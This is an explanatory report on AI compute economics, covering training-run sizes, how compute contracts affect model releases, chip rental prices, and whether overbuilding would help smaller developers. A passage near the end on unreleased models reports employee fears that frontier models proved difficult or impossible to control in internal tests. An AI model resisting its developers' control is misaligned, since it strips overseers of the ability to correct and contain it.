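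The cluster did not determine the release date. SpaceX planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In August Musk expected it before the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. Software may have caused part of the delay, as Musk said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs that train and run SpaceX's models.

Across the industry, the largest known training runs grew more slowly than the capacity to do them. In mid-2026 the largest on Epoch AI's list was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training compute for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by then.

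Enough chips existed for a larger run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so that site could have repeated Grok 4's training in a little over a month, or done a run more than twice as large in three. Labs keep most of these figures secret, so one may have done a larger run that outsiders don't know about. But if large data centres strongly pushed labs to do record-breaking runs, the known record would be unlikely to last a year.

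### Permitting a run and compelling one

New capacity allows a training run if the lab already wanted to do it and was waiting for the chips, but pushes the lab into it if the lab goes ahead only because the chips would otherwise earn nothing.

Growing capacity can permit a large training run by reducing how much of a lab's other work the run displaces. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months when the company had about 500,000. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and the same run would have taken only about a seventh of them.

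New data centres can let labs train models they already wanted to train. That probably explains the training at Abilene, and it may explain the size of the models at Colossus 2. It also speeds up AI progress, because a lab that has been waiting for chips can train its next model sooner.

The evidence that existing data centres force labs to train larger models is much weaker. Running costs are low, but SpaceX, the company with the most obvious spare capacity, responded by renting capacity to others. Its managers may have wanted to justify their spending, but renting also let them do that.

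There is little evidence yet of what labs do when fixed contracts leave them with spare compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to enormous purchases, but both have so far wanted more compute than they could get, so neither has had to decide what to do with chips it must pay for but can't use. Some of these commitments are also less binding than their headline values suggest. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs until 2029, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. A lab that is bound by its contract may look for paying customers for its spare compute before using it to train a larger model.

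A fall in demand could change this. If H100 rents dropped to 50 cents an hour, the opportunity cost of the 90-day run would fall from $590 million to $108 million, and more runs would be worth doing. If no one rented the chips, their owners could train models for the cost of electricity. But a lab that had lost its customers might struggle to pay for the researchers, data and experiments that a large run also needs. Companies with another source of income, such as Google and Meta, would be the most likely to train on idle chips.

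## Do compute commitments push companies to release AI faster and more widely?

Compute commitments give AI labs a strong reason to seek revenue, but it is hard to show that these commitments have brought any particular release forward. Competition explains most of the documented cases at least as well. Labs were also so short of compute in 2026 that they often limited access to their products or closed them, which suggests they were not trying to fill empty data centres.

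### Why fixed payments create a need for revenue

A lab usually has to order compute a year or two before it can use it, so it has to guess how many customers it will have. Under a fixed contract, it owes the money even if it gets fewer customers than it expected.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the danger of ordering too much compute on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order enough compute to support that revenue, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy.

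He also mentioned growth of five times a year and a delay of one year. The table works out the shortfall in each case.

| Growth in revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

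Amodei concluded that Anthropic should order less compute and accept that it might have to turn customers away. A lab that buys cautiously has smaller bills, so it is under less pressure to release products.

No lab can avoid releasing products altogether, though. Amodei pointed out that if a lab used all its compute for training, it would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute.

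If demand is lower than expected, a lab can also use the spare chips for research. In a simplified example, Amodei imagined a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training. With fewer customers, the lab loses money but has more compute for training. Ordering too much compute could therefore lead to stronger models instead of wider access, at least while the lab can cover its losses.

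Whether a commitment makes delay more expensive depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion a year and use $4 billion of compute to serve customers. If the lab pays only for the compute it uses, a three-month delay costs it $1.5 billion in profit. If it must pay for the chips anyway and has no other use for them, the delay costs it the full $2.5 billion in revenue. But if it can use the chips for something equally valuable, the commitment makes no difference, for the same sunk-cost reason as with training runs.

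A compute commitment can also affect release decisions because the lab might run out of cash. Payments may come due before enough revenue arrives, and investors may refuse to cover the gap unless they see growth.

### How much pressure is OpenAI under?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). That spending alone would exceed OpenAI's expected revenue for the year by about $15 billion.

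OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2027 forecast is based on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

That growth has recently stalled. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue is a yearly figure projected from a shorter period, and OpenAI would not say how it calculates its own.

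OpenAI's long-term spending plans have changed several times. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) put its commitments at up to $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 it was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). The forecast later rose to $750 billion (鲍 and 张, *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*). A July presentation put it at $856 billion, but Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February figure left out.

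In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Board members had also questioned Altman's efforts to obtain still more compute, according to Quartz (2026). A few days later, Friar said publicly that the company was beating its plan "at the highest level" and saw enormous demand (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI CFO Sees 'Vertical Wall of Demand' for Products*, 2026).

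OpenAI could afford a three-month delay like the one in the earlier example. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last nearly three years at its 2026 rate of cash burn. The $2.5 billion lost to the delay would equal about three weeks of that burn.

The pressure is more likely to come through investors. In July OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, more than twice what it now has. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. A disappointing quarter could make it harder to raise money later, even if OpenAI can easily pay this year's bills.

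### Advertising, bundling and agents

Advertising lets a lab earn money from people who use its models for free. OpenAI began testing it in early 2026, when, as Fortune noted, it was looking for revenue to offset the cost of chips, data centres and staff. Its advertising revenue has since risen from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but this is only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, according to 虎嗅网.

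Compute costs probably explain OpenAI's move to advertising better than competition does, because every free conversation costs the company money. But it would have those costs even if it rented its chips by the hour and had no long-term commitments. Advertising also has more effect on how many people a lab can afford to serve than on how soon it releases a new model.

Bundling a model into a product that people already pay for can spread it quickly. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, competition favored wide access but limited compute worked against it. At launch, Anthropic planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers by usage until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

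Anthropic later moved the deadline to July 7, according to Noqta (2026). Then, from July 20, it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans, with usage limits. According to The Decoder, the likely reason was competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) also credits competition, and wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve the extra users. If so, releasing a model more widely could slow work on the next one.

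OpenAI has also planned to combine ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its browser in a single "superapp", according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. OpenAI was then concentrating on fewer products in response to Anthropic and Google, so competition is again the simpler explanation.

OpenAI's decision to keep supplying models to Cursor, SpaceX's programming tool, is better evidence of pressure from compute bills. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI had planned to stop but reversed the decision, and that it also expanded its partnerships with Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce. A company that needs revenue has reason to sell to a rival's product. But OpenAI was also losing ground with business customers, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That gap would be reason enough for OpenAI to look for new sales, even without large compute bills.

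AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use much more inference than chatbots. A company with spare capacity would therefore have a reason to promote them. In October 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Duet, an agent that can act without waiting for a request. MacRumors describes it as Anthropic's answer to similar agents from Meta and OpenAI, which suggests that competition was a reason for the launch.

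Companies have also become stricter about charging for heavy use. In June 2026 GitHub began billing for Copilot, its programming assistant, by usage, and Anthropic separated automated use of its models from its subscription allowances, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). A company with idle chips would be more likely to offer heavy users a discount.

### Shorter testing and investor pressure

Cutting safety testing short would be the most dangerous way to bring a release forward. The evidence that compute bills lead companies to do this is indirect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei acknowledged in February 2026 that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. That pressure could come from compute bills, but a lab without them would still worry about losing customers to a rival.

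The timing and early reception of GPT-6.2 suggest that OpenAI may have rushed it. OpenAI released the model on November 17, 2026, about two months after GPT-6, in a quarter when it was counting on its annual revenue rate growing by about 40%. 虎嗅网 reports that one early tester found the model almost unusable for really complex tasks, and that Altman admitted OpenAI still had a lot to do to make it easier to work with.

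The complaints were about usefulness, though, and do not show that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. The poor reception hurt sales. GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending through the interface for software developers, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. A lab that badly needs revenue therefore also has a reason to wait until its model is good.

Shareholders may add to the pressure now that Anthropic is publicly traded. But the company raised more than $100 billion in its November 2026 offering, as Dina notes, so it can also pay for compute for longer without new products. The shares have traded for only a few weeks, too short a time to show which effect is stronger.

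Preparing for a possible listing may already have encouraged Anthropic to release Fable 5, because a successful new model would have helped to attract investors. Anthropic released the model during these preparations, while also calling for a worldwide mechanism to slow frontier AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. However, Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release a model of this kind, and strong competition from OpenAI may also have encouraged the release.

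### Scarce compute and restricted access

Expensive compute can also lead a company to withdraw a product. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Sora had topped Apple's App Store after its launch but had fallen out of the top 100 by January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). Its falling popularity made it easy to give up when other teams needed the chips.

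In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in the model's technical report that it had decided against a general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it planned to develop safeguards, test them on a less risky model, and eventually release models as capable as Mythos to everyone. Fable 5 followed on June 9. It passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Enterprise DNA mentions that a government suspension interrupted access in the first month.

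Safety may not have been the only reason for the restriction. The essay *Too dangerous or just too expensive?* considers whether Anthropic lacked the compute to offer Mythos widely. According to a blog post by Miraflow, Anthropic had called the model "very expensive to serve". Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

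Either explanation weakens the idea that compute commitments push companies to release models. The June release seems unlikely to have been an attempt to cover the cost of the chips that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent from SpaceX. Anthropic had announced its goal before it signed that contract, and it had so little spare capacity in June that it planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks. The new chips may have made the release possible, but Anthropic already had plenty of uses for them.

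### The models that labs have not released

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios's conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

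Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

OpenAI was therefore holding back stronger models at a time when its revenue had stalled. This is some of the best evidence against compute commitments having a strong effect on releases, although the models may also have been too expensive to serve or unfinished. It does not rule out a weaker effect, because the companies might have held the models back for longer if their commitments had been smaller.

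Both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A lab that did this would still need revenue, but it could use its best model for its own research and sell weaker ones. Some insiders also suggest selling businesses and scientists products built on the strongest models, without giving them the models themselves. But keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Anthropic told Mills. Compute bills might then lead a lab to use a dangerous model more widely inside the company, and public release dates would not reveal that risk.

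### How could researchers measure the effect?

Researchers could compare a company's model releases before and after it signs a large compute contract. For example, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, with all the planned capacity due by the end of 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. Researchers could check whether OpenAI then took less time to release finished models, or offered new models to more users.

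Simply comparing how quickly and widely labs release AI under larger and smaller compute commitments would be misleading, because the contracts provide chips as well as create payment obligations. A lab may release a model sooner because it has enough capacity to serve it. It may also sign the contract because it already expects a successful release.

OpenAI's revenue and capacity have grown together in this way. Its annual revenue rate rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), or about $10 billion per gigawatt of capacity in each year. But more capacity also lets OpenAI serve more customers, who help pay for that capacity, so the pattern is weak evidence on whether compute bills drive releases.

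Comparing labs with different contracts would be more informative. If compute bills speed up releases, labs that must pay whether or not they use the chips should release models sooner than labs that can cancel, as Anthropic can with SpaceX. The effect should also be stronger at OpenAI, which depends on investors, than at Google, which has large profits from other businesses. Researchers would need to account for rivals' releases and for AI tools that speed up development at every lab.

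Internal records would be the best evidence of whether compute commitments speed up releases. Comparing a lab's original test schedule with the testing it did would show whether it cut tests short, and board papers might show whether compute payments were the reason. The reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic does not include such comparisons, so it can't show how large the effect is.

A clearer test may come if a lab's new data centres open while its sales are flat. Most of the 6 gigawatts that OpenAI has ordered from Oracle is still under development, according to 鲍 and 张. In September, a person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company was very short of compute. If OpenAI later had idle chips and little cash, delaying a release would cost it much more than it does now.

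## Would overbuilding make AI cheap and widely available?

A surplus of AI chips would make AI cheaper and help spread models that are a little behind the best ones. It would do less to help smaller developers overtake the largest labs. A surplus doesn't explain why AI became cheaper in 2026, because chip rents rose for most of the year while the price of using AI models fell.

### How idle chips lower prices

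The chips and the building are sunk costs, so a data centre owner with too few customers is better off renting out chips at any price that covers electricity, staff and repairs than leaving them idle.

Suppose two providers each own 100,000 identical chips. Running a chip costs $0.40 an hour, and a provider needs $2 an hour to cover both that and the purchase price. Customers want 90,000 chips in total and would pay up to $3 an hour for each.

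If both providers charge $2 and split the customers, each makes $72,000 an hour after running costs. But if one cuts its price to $1.90, it wins every customer and makes $135,000 an hour. Its rival now has no customers and can only win them back by cutting its own price, so the two have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $0.40.

The price stops falling earlier if neither provider can supply every customer. If customers want 120,000 chips, a provider that is undercut can still rent out the 20,000 chips its rival can't supply. At $3 an hour each, they make a profit of $52,000 an hour. The provider would make the same profit by undercutting its rival and renting out all 100,000 of its own chips at $0.92 an hour, so it has no reason to charge less than that.

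| Chips customers want | Idle chips | Price at which undercutting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 110,000 | $0.40 |
| 120,000 | 80,000 | $0.92 |
| 160,000 | 40,000 | $1.96 |
| 200,000 | none | $3.00 |

A moderate surplus can therefore lower prices a lot without bringing them down to the cost of running the chips. If a fifth of them sat idle, the price could fall by about a third.

Real providers have some protection from price wars. Long contracts fix many prices for years, and a large cluster with fast connections between its chips can do work that scattered chips can't.

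Companies that sell access to AI models face the same pressure when their models are similar. The pressure is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so several cloud companies can offer the same model, and customers have little reason to pay one company more than another.

### How the rental market went from surplus to shortage

The AI boom began with a lot of unused industrial capacity. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips. Most office work had also moved to computers, where AI could help with it. Newman expects some of these advantages to run out eventually.

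The rental market had its own surplus until late 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, specialist clouds had plenty of spare chips and competed on price to keep them rented. Most people in the industry expected H100 rents to drop further once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. The rent on a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025. That was still about 15 times the cost of the electricity, so the price war was much milder than the one in the example.

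Demand then rose faster than supply. AI programming agents, open-weight models, and tools for making images and video became popular. Memory chips became several times more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new clusters, which made the shortage worse. By March 2026 the one-year rent had reached $2.35. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 older chips, half the providers it asked had sold out.

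Rents for older chips kept rising later in the year. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rent on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, rose 22% in the month to September 7. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips were renting H100s instead.

The table compares the main indexes. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, and its prices come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

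| Index | Chip | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Ornn | H100 | $2.69 (August 2026) | $3.28 (September 2026) |
| Specialist clouds, completed rentals | H100 | $2.62 (September 2026) | $2.74 (October 2026) |
| Ornn | B200 | $6.38 (September 2026) | $8.92 (December 2026) |
| SemiAnalysis | B200 | $5.52 (September 2026) | $6.62 (December 2026) |

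All of these rents rose, but the indexes show different levels. In December, Ornn's figure for the B200 was 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's, most likely because the two cover different kinds of rental. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and focuses on contracts, which make up most of the market. Ornn tracks completed deals and seems to give more weight to short rentals, whose prices react faster to a shortage.

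The specialist-cloud index gives more influence to high-volume rentals, according to EconoTimes, which would lower the result if large customers get discounts.

Advertised prices are the least reliable guide. SemiAnalysis explains that providers leave them unchanged for long periods, then raise them when nearly all their chips are busy or lower them when too many are idle. The share of chips in use therefore shows a change in demand sooner than the advertised price does.

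### Did SpaceX and Anthropic have too many chips?

In late November 2026, news outlets reported that SpaceX had cut its rents and that Anthropic was giving up 50,000 chips. Parekh traces the story to a note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients on November 24. Other accounts, such as 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), repeat that note, so they aren't independent confirmation.

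The fullest account is *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news service Cailianshe. SpaceX had lowered its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid for large ones. The cut removed most of the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce. But the new price was still close to the market rate of $10.87 for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip.

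Anthropic had not yet returned any chips, but according to the note it would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate at the time. These chips amount to about 4% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and 0.3% of the world's working stock.

Anthropic was also taking more capacity from SpaceX overall, and its payments were due to reach $3.1 billion a month from December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). It may simply have been replacing old chips with better ones. Its plans after that are less clear. Anthropic executives told analysts the SpaceX agreement would not continue beyond mid-2027, while Musk says Anthropic will very probably want to rent much more.

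According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk also said that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper. Tightly connected clusters cost more than before, and SpaceX's average GPU rental price was rising. Musk has an interest in making SpaceX's chips look scarce, but his claim is consistent with the SemiAnalysis note, which reported price cuts only for small Blackwell clusters.

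Chip rents fell across the market in November. By November 23, Ornn's index was down 24% from its October peak for the B300, 16% from its November peak for the H200 and 9% for the B200. A new American rule probably contributed by stopping Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the rule had caused a small, one-time drop. The head of a cloud company estimated that the rule might free about a gigawatt of capacity, which he thought was too little to cause an extreme glut.

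Some companies have chips they don't need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some AI startups rented too many servers. But a chip bought at December's prices could still pay for itself in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). In a real glut, a chip might never pay for itself.

A larger surplus could develop in 2027. Parekh notes that JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* reports that SpaceX is buying far more chips than it needs and looking for large tenants. It cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX will receive 20 to 40% of Nvidia's main server racks next year.

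Buyers can also cut their orders, which would limit the surplus. SemiAnalysis has lowered its forecast of global spending on AI chips in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion, partly because it expects weaker demand and tighter financing (马 (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*).

### Why AI gets cheaper even when chips do not

AI companies usually charge by the token. The cost of producing a million tokens is the hourly rent for a chip divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that it produces in an hour. Better algorithms, better chips and surplus chips can all reduce this cost. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

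| | Rent per chip-hour | Tokens per chip-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4 | 2 million | $2.00 |
| Better algorithms | $4 | 8 million | $0.50 |
| Better chips | $8 | 8 million | $1.00 |
| Surplus chips | $1 | 2 million | $0.50 |

A better algorithm might let a smaller model give answers as good as a larger one's, so each chip can serve more people. This saving lasts, and later improvements add to it. A surplus of chips only lowers the price of renting them, and that price goes back up when customers rent the spare ones.

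Surplus chips cannot explain most of the long-run fall in prices. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Even if the rent for an H100 chip fell from $2.74 an hour to the cost of its electricity, AI would become only about 24 times cheaper, and this could happen only once. But the measurements may overstate how much cheaper useful work became, because developers sometimes tune small models to do well on particular tests.

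China's price war also began without a glut of chips, as American export controls were limiting what Chinese companies could buy. In May 2024 the lab DeepSeek offered its V2 model for 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan for output. That month ByteDance launched a model at 0.8 yuan for input, Alibaba cut the input price of one of its models by 97% to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two models free. DeepSeek had designed V2 to run with much less memory, and its larger rivals could afford to lose money while they competed for cloud customers.

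In September 2025 DeepSeek charged 2 yuan for input and 3 for output, more than in 2024, but for a far better model. So the price of a token can rise while the price of a given level of capability falls.

Chip rents and token prices also diverged in late 2026. Ornn's rent for the B200 rose 48% between late August and late November, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. If Anthropic had paid market rents, it would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same profit margin. But it has long contracts and uses several kinds of chip, so its costs probably rose less. Customers may also have switched to its cheaper models, which would lower the average price.

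*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition can therefore make AI cheaper even when chips are scarce, although the sellers earn less.

Customers have responded to lower prices by using more AI, but not always by enough to keep total spending growing. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, found that its customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July, then less than 2% in August and September combined. Growth had partly recovered by mid-November, when spending was up 12% from a month earlier, with usage up 27% and the average price down 11% to $0.45 per million tokens. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks many businesses already have models good enough for their work, so further price cuts create little new demand. If he is right,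 customers would take longer to absorb a surplus of chips.

### How followers catch up

Lower prices help those who could use AI but can't afford much of it, such as students, small businesses and public services in poorer countries. Open-weight models also let a hospital run AI on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and let a university study how a model works or adapt it to a local language.

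These models are useful partly because their developers can get close to the frontier with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers can make up for having a tenth as much compute as their leading competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Copying ideas saves some research, because a lab that knows a method works doesn't have to try all the alternatives. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. DeepSeek's, called R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, perhaps a tenth as many as o1 did.

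At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, a training run of that size would cost about $8 million at $2.74 an hour, or $1.4 million if a glut reduced the rent to 50 cents. But copying doesn't eliminate the cost of experiments, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D budgets show. Leading labs can also copy useful ideas from smaller rivals, especially those that publish their models.

Followers can also train on text written by a stronger model, which is usually called distillation. This probably narrows the gap more than copying ideas does, and Epoch AI thinks it may reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. At Fable 5's output price of $50 per million tokens, those would cost $5 million, so even high prices would not stop a well-funded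 lab.

Distillation works better for some skills than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1. On difficult science questions, it scored 62%, compared with 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distilled models can therefore look closer to the frontier on a few tests than they are in general.

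Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, although a major breakthrough could change that. Leading labs can also slow the followers by keeping their best models private, because distilling a model requires access to it.

Wide access also makes misuse easier. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. It loses that control once people download the model, because they can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Cheap chips also let an attacker run many copies at once. When Anthropic limits access to a model's hacking abilities, for example, that protects others only until someone releases an open model with similar skills. Defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses, but they have less time if open models catch up faster.

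### Would a surplus help followers or the largest labs more?

If chip rents halved, every lab could rent twice as much compute with the same budget, but a lab with ten times its rival's budget could still rent ten times as much compute as that rival.

Followers would narrow the gap in compute if the largest labs were stuck with old, more expensive contracts. Suppose a large lab has committed to paying $2.74 an hour per chip, and a follower with a tenth of its budget can rent the same chips for 50 cents. The follower gets 5.5 times as many chips for each dollar, so the large lab has less than twice the follower's compute instead of ten times as much. This effect would last only until the large lab's contracts ended, it used an exit clause like Anthropic's with SpaceX, or it rented some of the cheap chips itself.

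If Musk is right that only small deployments of chips are getting cheaper, followers can use them to serve customers and run small experiments, but large training runs will stay expensive. The spare clusters SpaceX had in 2026 went mostly to leading labs. Even Colossus 1, which SpaceX had trouble connecting to its other data centres, went to Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

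A modest surplus of compute would probably help the largest labs more than their followers, because the largest labs could still use nearly all the spare capacity profitably and outbid everyone else for it. Followers would benefit most from a glut so large that even the leading labs had more chips than they could use.

Chinese developers produce many of the most popular open-weight models, but they might gain little even if overbuilding made compute cheap. An American rule is adding to the supply of chips elsewhere by preventing Chinese developers from renting them. Cheap capacity in the United States would help American companies run Chinese models that are already public, but it would not give the developers in China more compute to train the next ones.

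## If the spending is a bubble, will what is left behind speed up later AI?

A crash in AI spending would slow frontier AI at first. The infrastructure left behind could speed it up later, but the chips would help for only a few years. Buildings, grid connections, power plants and chip factories would stay useful for much longer, mainly by letting companies start building again quickly.

### The case for productive bubbles

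A railway is still there after the company that built it goes bankrupt. A new owner can buy it for a fraction of what it cost to build and charge low fares, because it doesn't have to recover what the first investors spent. Their losses in effect subsidize everyone who uses the line.

The economist Carlota Perez developed a theory of this pattern in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. A technological revolution begins as "a small fact and a big promise", she writes in a passage reproduced in Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025). She divides each revolution into an installation period, when investors fund a frenzy of building, and a deployment period, when the technology becomes a normal part of business and society. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) explains that each period lasts 20 to 30 years, with a crash and economic stagnation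 in between.

Perez thinks that whether a "golden age" follows the crash depends on "the institutional and social choices made" (quoted in Stratechery, technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter).

Carlota Perez's theory is hard to apply to AI. Her website quotes her as saying that every cycle of innovation has had crashes and that today's is "no different". But if AI is a new revolution that began around 2022, a crash in 2027 would come after five years instead of 20 or 30. If AI belongs to the computer revolution of the 1970s, its installation period probably ended with the dot-com crash.

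Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make a different case in their 2024 book *Boom*, which Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* quotes at length. They defend what they call inflection bubbles, in which "investors decide that the future will be meaningfully different from the past". Such a bubble leads many companies to invest in the same future at once, which makes each investment less risky. In the 1990s, for example, internet providers made online shops more viable, and the shops gave people more reason to go online. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Hobart sees the same process in AI. If the chip manufacturer TSMC did not believe in AI, it would build too few factories, Nvidia could not ship enough chips, and models would stop improving.

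Hobart and Huber contrast these with more harmful bubbles, such as the one in American subprime mortgages. But the two kinds are much easier to tell apart afterwards, so the distinction helps little in judging a boom still under way.

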